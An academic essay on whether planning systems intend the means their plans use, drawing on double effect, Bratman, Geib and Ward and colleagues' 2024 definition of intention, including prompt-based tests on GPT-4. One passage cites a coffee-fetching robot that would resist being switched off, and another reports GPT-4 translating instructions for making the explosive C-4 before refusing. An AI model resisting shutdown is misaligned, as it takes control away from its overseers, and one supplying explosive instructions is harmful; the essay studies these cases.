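Riedl and Young tested whether readers could follow the characters' motives. Thirty-two students each read one of two *Aladdin* stories, the first from IPOCL and the second from an ordinary planner. They then rated answers to "why" questions about the characters from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). QUEST, a psychological model of how people answer questions about stories, predicted which answers were good.

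| Answers that QUEST classed as | Mean rating, IPOCL story | Mean rating, ordinary story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | 3.20 | 2.99 |
| poor | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Both differences are in the expected direction, but only the second is significant at the 5% level. The IPOCL story was also longer and stated some motives outright, for example that Aladdin "wants King Jafar to have the magic lamp". Riedl and Young expect the same result without such sentences, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the narration.

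Even a clearer result would concern only how the story reads. Riedl and Young define believability by what an audience perceives, and Ware and Siler, in *The Sabre Narrative Planner*, describe a planner that guides characters towards global goals but makes them "seem autonomous". A frame of commitment lets readers interpret a plan as intentional, but it doesn't show that anything has intentions. Whether the planner itself has intentions is a separate question. In the bribery story, the planner adds the bribe because the author wants a corrupt President, and gives the Villain a motive for it afterwards.

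## From means to intentions

A story planner gives its characters motives so that readers can follow them. With a robot that carries out its own plan, one can ask whether it really intends the effects that the plan uses. An argument that it does has three premises:

1. A planner intends its explicit goal.
2. Whoever intends an end and adopts a plan for it also intends what the plan uses as a means to that end.
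3. In this plan, the fact e is a means to the goal.

The conclusion is that the planner intends e. In the delivery plan UNLOCK, OPEN, CARRY, DIM, e could be the open door. To show that the robot doesn't intend to make a noise, one must also assume that a planner intends only its ends and means.

A sound argument of this kind would simplify the doctrine of double effect. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 version, a plan that used a harm as a means to its goal would also violate the clause against intending a bad effect. The clause about means would then matter only when a harm was a means to a good effect outside the goal.

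### Does a planner intend its goal?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take this premise to be trivial for a STRIPS-style planner. They want an explicit goal because they deny that one can work out a system's intentions from utilities alone. In their example, two self-driving cars have the same utility functions and available actions, and each has to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other car complies with double effect.

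The example works only if the utilities are those of whoever is judging the cars. If they described what each car tries to maximise, they would presumably include a liking for killing dogs, and so would differ between the two cars. The trolley simulations do use the judge's utilities, since a death counts as −1 whatever the agent wants.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also point out that winning a million dollars has high utility, yet most rational people don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. They conclude that an intention depends at least on utility and the perceived chance of success, and leave open how the two combine. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) gives a stronger reason to keep intentions separate from desires and beliefs. People sometimes settle in advance on one of several conflicting, equally attractive options. Their desires and beliefs don't favour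 that option, but once they have settled on it, their choice guides what they do next. A planner that chooses between two equally short corridors is in a similar position.

A planner might intend its goal even though a user chose it, just as a courier can intend to deliver a parcel to an address that a customer chose. In the 2017 trolley simulations, too, the modeller writes that the agent ought to save the two people on the track, and the logic derives the agent's intention from this obligation, the agent's belief in it and the agent's knowledge of the situation. Unlike a courier, however, a classical planner has no step at which it accepts or rejects its goal.

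Some programs even run planners on goals they aren't designed to achieve. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach, introduced by Ramirez and Geffner in 2009, in which an observer uses planning to infer someone else's goal. The observer checks how well the person's actions fit a good plan for each of several possible goals. If the person might be a burglar, one of those goals is a successful burglary. The planner then has an explicit goal and returns a plan for it, but nothing in the system intends a burglary.

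An explicit goal is therefore not enough. The premise becomes plausible when a system carries out the plan in order to reach the goal, as the delivery robot does. The best candidate for having intentions is then the whole robot, including the program that executes the plan, rather than the planner alone.

### What an intention does

The second premise moves from ends to means. The usual illustration is Bratman's version of the two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and so terrorize the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school and knows that the children will die. He has worried a lot about this but decided that destroying the plant is worth it. According to Bratman, common sense holds that Terror Bomber intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber only expects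 them. Bratman is more interested in this psychological difference than in whether it matters morally.

Legal and technical work on AI makes the same assumption. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adopts Hal Ashton's requirement of means-end consistency, which says that an agent that intends a final outcome also intends the intermediate outcomes that help bring it about. In the paper's example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. However, a requirement on definitions of intention isn't independent evidence that the assumption is true.

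Bratman's account of the role of intentions offers better support. *Intentions in Means-End Planning* (Geib 1992) quotes his claim that intentions "pose problems for deliberation" and provide "a filter of admissibility for options". Someone who intends to reach an end has to work out how, and rejects options that would get in the way. Intentions also guide effort, as in Bratman's example of a video game player who steers a missile towards a target, watches where it is going, and stops trying on seeing it hit.

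For Terror Bomber, the children's deaths play all three roles. He has to find out when the school is full, turn down any other operation that would cause an evacuation, and, if the bomb misses the school, he has reason to try again. Strategic Bomber has no such concerns, and his plan is unaffected if the children leave before the raid.

Each role suggests a test for a robot. The tests and expected results below are not from Bratman, and they assume a robot that monitors its plan and can change it.

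| Role of an intention | Test | Open door | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poses further problems | Prevent the effect | The robot looks for another way to open the door | The robot carries on |
| Rules out conflicting options | Offer a step that would undo or prevent the effect | The robot will not close the door before CARRY | The robot has no objection to oiling the hinges |
| Guides effort | Interfere while the robot is acting | The robot pushes until the door is open | The robot does not check for a noise |

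A program that prints a plan and stops can't pass any of these tests, which is another reason to attribute intentions, if at all, to the system that carries out the plan.

Preventing an effect may not show whether the agent intended it. Suppose the parcel also fits through a hatch. When the door jams, the robot may use the hatch, but this doesn't show that it never intended to open the door. Geib distinguishes re-planning, in which an agent looks for a new method, from action repair, in which it removes whatever made the old one fail. If a car won't start because there is a potato in the tailpipe, the driver can re-plan by travelling some other way or repair the action by taking the potato out. Either way, the driver had intended to start the car.

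It is also unclear what it shows if the robot does try the door again. When the door is the only way in, any robot that still has the goal of delivering the parcel will try to open it, even if it has dropped its old plan and replanned from that goal. The test is more informative when the hatch is as easy to use as the door. A robot that replans has no reason to prefer the door, whereas one that is committed to its plan will keep trying the door for a while.

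Guiding effort is not enough for an intention either, as another of Bratman's examples shows. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. But intending to hit each target would be inconsistent with what the player knows, which Bratman regards as irrational. He concludes that the player can try to hit a target, and even hit it intentionally, without intending to hit it. Likewise, a robot might push against two doors that can't both be open, even though it has no plan that includes opening both.

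Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, from indirect intent, a broader legal sense that also covers side effects that are almost certain. In a STRIPS task every effect of an action is certain, so a planner would indirectly intend everything its plan causes, including the noise. The distinction between means and side effects therefore matters only for direct intent.

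### Two programs, one plan

Whether e is a means depends on the finished plan, but Bratman's roles concern how an agent reaches a plan and what it does afterwards. Partial-order planners such as SNLP, which add steps without immediately fixing their order, fit these roles better than forward-search planners do. When SNLP works on the delivery task, door-open first poses a problem, because it is a precondition of CARRY and no step supplies it yet. Once OPEN supplies it, the stored causal link rules out closing the door between OPEN and CARRY. The noise doesn't pose a problem or rule anything out.

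A forward search in its simplest form never makes opening the door a subgoal, and it returns only the sequence of actions. But many forward planners also use heuristics that work backwards. Rosa and colleagues' planner starts with the goal facts, chooses an action that adds each one, adds that action's missing preconditions to the facts to be achieved, and repeats, ignoring deletions. On the delivery task this leads from parcel-in-lab to door-open and then to door-unlocked, much as in SNLP. The planner turns the results into probabilities and does not keep the links, so it has searched for a way to open the door but keeps no commitment to opening it.

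In deciding what a robot intends, how it uses the plan matters more than how the planner found it. Suppose SNLP's robot discards the links and executes the steps without checking their effects. Another robot gets the same sequence from a forward search, recovers the links by working backwards through the plan, and uses them to monitor its progress. If the door stays shut, only the second robot will notice and try again. By Bratman's tests, the second robot has the better claim to intend the door to be open, although its planner never set this as a subgoal.

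The same sequence of actions can also go with different intentions. This can happen in three ways:

- *Different goals.* UNLOCK, OPEN is a plan for door-open and also a plan for noise. A robot with the first goal makes the noise as a side effect, and a robot with the second opens the door as a side effect.
- *Different action descriptions.* Two bombers both plan BOMB, ACCEPT-SURRENDER. One thinks that the surrender requires civilians-dead, and the other thinks that it requires factory-destroyed.
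- *Different links.* A lamp and a candle both light a room. One robot has recorded that the lamp supplies the light for LOOK, and the other has recorded the candle. If the lamp fails, a robot that strictly follows its links will repair the lamp in the first case and carry on in the second.

The definitions of a means depend on the goal and the action descriptions, so they can distinguish the first two kinds of case but not the third, where the robots have the same task and the same plan. An agent's intentions can therefore be more specific than the relation between means and ends in its plan.

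The action descriptions must also be the ones the robot uses. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, nervously loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. Similarly, a robot might open a door and make a noise that alerts a colleague, who then clears the way to the laboratory. If the robot's model contains no such colleague, the robot didn't intend the noise, even though it helped the delivery.

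It is hard to control for these differences when the agents are fictional people. Di Nucci argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the standard story does not fully specify the bombers' worlds or their psychologies. If their worlds differ, that might explain the moral difference without appeal to double effect. With planners, we can give two systems the same initial state and actions and change only the goal.

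### Preconditions that already contain intentions

Geib's objection to preconditions casts doubt on the premise that e is a means. *A Reconsideration of Preconditions* (Geib 1992) argues that preconditions often encode the agent's intentions without making them explicit. In a STRIPS model of toy blocks, PICKUP(A) requires block A to be clear, meaning that no other block is on top of it. Lifting a block doesn't logically or physically require this. If block B is on top, a person can move B first, lift both blocks together, or pull A out from underneath. An agent might need A to be clear because it doesn't want to move B or have B fall and break.

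Now let the goal be to hold A. The planner moves B to the table and then picks up A, so clear(A) is a means under every definition that relies on preconditions. This suggests that the robot intends A to be clear, but if Geib is right, we are only recovering an intention that the modeller wrote into the action.

His example of traffic rules illustrates the problem. A car can drive through a red light, but a modeller may write the green light as a precondition of crossing the junction. If a robot then presses a button to change the light, the green light is a means to getting across. The precondition represents the robot's obedience to traffic rules, so we can't infer from it that the car would have stayed put without the green light.

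In the dissertation proposal, Geib adds that the right preconditions depend on what the agent wants from an action. His action UNSTACK takes block X off block Y and puts it on the table. The action consists of moving to X, grasping it, lifting it, moving to the table and letting go. Once the robot has lifted X, Y is clear. If clearing Y is the only goal, it doesn't matter whether the last two steps succeed.

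This can create false means. Suppose, going beyond Geib's example, that UNSTACK requires free space on the table, and the robot first makes some by removing a cup. If we delete the effect "there is free space", the robot has to skip UNSTACK, so the space counts as a means to clearing Y under the effect-deletion test. But the robot could have cleared Y by lifting X and holding it in the air.

One reply is that the robot plans with the model it has. If its only way of lifting A requires A to be clear, it relies on A being clear, even if the modeller wrote that condition for other reasons. This reply works for explaining the robot's behaviour, but it is weaker if we want to hold the robot responsible, because some of the intentions we find may reflect the modeller's caution or convenience.

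Geib concluded that planners should do without preconditions and represent intentions explicitly. His system, ItPlanS, distinguishes positive intentions, which are things to do or bring about, from negative ones, such as not breaking any block. It can attempt any action at any time, and it positively intends an action for as long as that action is in its plan. Strictly speaking, agents in Geib's account intend only actions. Intending a state means intending some action, perhaps not yet specified, that will bring it about. In these terms, the delivery robot intends to do something that opens the door.

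One effect can still be a means to another when actions have no preconditions. In ItPlanS, the action GRASP has rules for its results, and under one of them the block ends up in the robot's hand only if the hand is in front of the block and near it. If the robot moves its hand there first, the hand's position is a means to holding the block. A removal test can detect this by removing the position and simulating GRASP again. The dependence now comes from a rule about what happens in the world rather than from one about when the robot may act. This answers part of Geib's objection, though modellers can also write mistaken rules about results.

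### What if the effect were guaranteed?

Ward and colleagues say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. This definition doesn't use preconditions or the steps of a plan. In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

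The full definition uses *structural causal influence models*. These are networks of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with separate variables for the agent's decision and its utility. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, U its total utility and Y a set of variables. Leaving aside randomness, the agent intends the values that π gives to Y if, for some π′,

U(π) ≤ U(π′, with Y fixed at the values it has under π)

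and no smaller set of variables satisfies this condition. In the random case, the formula compares expected utilities and also looks for the smallest set of circumstances in which fixing Y is enough.

Using a set of variables allows an agent to act for several reasons. In another example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, none of which would have been enough alone. If all three were guaranteed, she could just as well keep her money. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but this isn't in the smallest such set, so she doesn't intend it.

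Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In the delivery task, no such path goes through the noise.

Their test guarantees an effect under a different plan, whereas the effect-deletion test removes it from the actual plan. The two tests often agree, but not always. The following comparison, which is not from the paper, assumes that reaching the goal is worth 1, that actions subtract nothing from that value, and that the alternatives are the same plan without some of its steps. As before, the robot skips inapplicable steps.

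| Effect | A means by effect deletion? | Intended by the 2024 definition? | Reason for the second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| door-open in the delivery | yes | yes | With the door open anyway, CARRY, DIM is enough |
| noise in the delivery | no | no | It does not help any alternative |
| civilians-dead, with a blockade as a second route to peace | no | yes | With the deaths guaranteed, ACCEPT-SURRENDER alone ends the war |
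| fridge-empty, when the robot serves a coke and refills the fridge | yes | no | With the coke served anyway, doing nothing is enough |
| hostages-held, when raiders exchange hostages for peace | yes | no | With the territory held anyway, doing nothing is enough |

The 2024 definition handles the bombing and fridge cases better. In the bombing case, it guarantees one harm and drops the rest of the plan, so the second route to peace doesn't obscure that harm's role.

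The result for the hostages looks wrong. It arises because RAID captures the territory and the hostages in a single step, so no alternative has one without the other. The result changes if taking the hostages is a separate step after the raid. If the hostages were guaranteed, the raiders could skip that step and still exchange them for peace, so they intend to hold the hostages. The robot can't separate serving the coke from emptying the fridge in this way, so the two cases differ in practice. But a modeller could still hide the intention by combining two steps into one.

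The definition also has a behavioural version, which doesn't require knowing the agent's utility or beliefs. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. To test a planner, the observer could add door-open to the initial state and run the planner again, without seeing the search or the causal links. A planner that looks for the shortest plan then returns CARRY, DIM. If the observer adds noise instead, the planner returns the same four steps as before.

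A planner that accepts any valid plan might still return UNLOCK and OPEN when the door is already open, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it doesn't intend the door to be open. Ward and colleagues prove that their two versions agree for agents that choose optimally under every such change and switch policy only when they gain from it. Without action costs, a plan with useless steps is as good as one without them, so even an optimal planner may not reveal its intentions.

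Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with the coin in different places, changed its route to collect it. According to Ward and colleagues, only the second agent intended to get the coin. They acknowledge that checking every set of outcomes is infeasible. Strictly, the test shows only that getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

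### Goal recognition

Goal recognition also starts from behaviour but infers ends rather than means. Early systems compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. Ramirez and Geffner's method replaces the library with a planner, which finds an optimal or nearly optimal plan for each possible goal.

Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot unlock and open the laboratory door. If the possible goals are parcel-in-lab and noise, both fit perfectly, because UNLOCK, OPEN is the shortest way to make a noise and also the start of the shortest delivery. If the robot then carries the parcel in, parcel-in-lab fits better, since CARRY adds nothing to a plan for making a noise. The observer can then work out the means from the inferred goal and the action descriptions, without reading the goal from the robot's program, but still needs a definition of a means.

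Rosa and colleagues reverse the method and use goal recognition to help a planner search. An observer watches a partial plan and asks how likely it is that its author is heading for the goal. The planner then prefers to continue partial plans that look more "goal-intended". In the idealised version, the observer has a sample of complete action sequences, some of which reach the goal G. For a partial plan O, it can calculate two scores:

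- P(O | G) is the share of the sampled plans for G that start with O.
- P(G | O) is the share of the sampled sequences starting with O that reach G.

Sequences can have different weights, for example to favour short ones. The delivery task has exactly four sequences that never revisit a state and continue as long as possible, and all of them reach the goal. They differ only in the position of DIM. With equal weights, P(G | O) is therefore 1 for every partial plan. But P(O | G) is 3/4 if O is UNLOCK and 1/4 if O is DIM, because three of the four sequences begin with UNLOCK and one begins with DIM. The goal requires both actions, so DIM's lower score doesn't mean that the robot intends it less.

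Since no planner can list all these sequences for a large task, Rosa and colleagues sample simplified plans that ignore deletions to estimate how likely each fact is to become true on the way to the goal. They use these estimates to break ties in an existing forward-search planner, BFWS(f5). On 1,831 benchmark problems, the original planner solved 1,510. The version based on P(O | G) solved 1,560 on average, and the version based on P(G | O) solved 1,556. Both usually examined fewer states, but their plans tended to be longer.

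These scores do not distinguish means from side effects. In the delivery task, every simplified plan contains OPEN, the only action that adds door-open and the only one that adds noise. The method estimates the probability of a fact from the actions that add it, so it gives both facts the same value. Making the noise would count as much as opening the door toward rating a partial plan as goal-intended. This is harmless in a search heuristic, since the two facts always occur together in this task. But "intention" in this work describes whole courses of action that seem to lead to a goal, and doesn't specify which of their effects an agent intends.

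### Systems that are not classical planners

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to any autonomous system's intentions and prohibitions at every moment to check it against double effect. They call this a gray-box requirement. They think the check is impossible for a black box, which only takes in observations and produces actions. One could ask the system to state its intentions, but would then have to trust its answer.

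The argument from means changes what we need to know. We no longer need a complete list of the system's intentions, because we can derive those that concern means. But for this we need to know:

- what the system is trying to achieve;
- which separate facts make up a state;
- how it expects its actions to change those facts;
- which plan or policy it is carrying out.

A removal test also requires a way to rerun the plan without one of its effects, in a simulation if not in reality.

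Many systems lack some of this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord discuss partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard framework for agents that act under uncertainty. A POMDP agent's only goal is to maximise reward, and its states are not divided into separate facts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest dividing states into variables and giving each value its own utility, which makes it possible to say that an action caused one good effect and one bad one. They also suggest specifying goal states that the agent should reach while collecting reward. These supply an end, though the designer has to ensure that the agent pursues them.

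A language model may have no action descriptions to inspect, so Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural test to GPT-4 by changing its prompts. In one case, they told it to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. By their definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

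Ward and colleagues also tested for an intended means. This time the prompt explained that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and gave hints for that word. Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana". The written reasoning may be unreliable, but the change in behaviour is separate evidence that "monkey" was a means. These tests were demonstrations with individual conversations, and the researchers treated any difference in the meaning of the replies as a change of policy.

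Another of their tests shows how the method can fail. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implies that it had intended the user to know how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised this from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful because of the new wording.

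In a STRIPS task, one can add a fact to the initial state without changing anything else. But a sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change how the model interprets the situation and which of its aims takes priority. If the model's behaviour then changes, this is weak evidence of intention unless the behaviour changes in the same way when the outcome is guaranteed by other means, such as telling GPT-4 that the user already has a translation.
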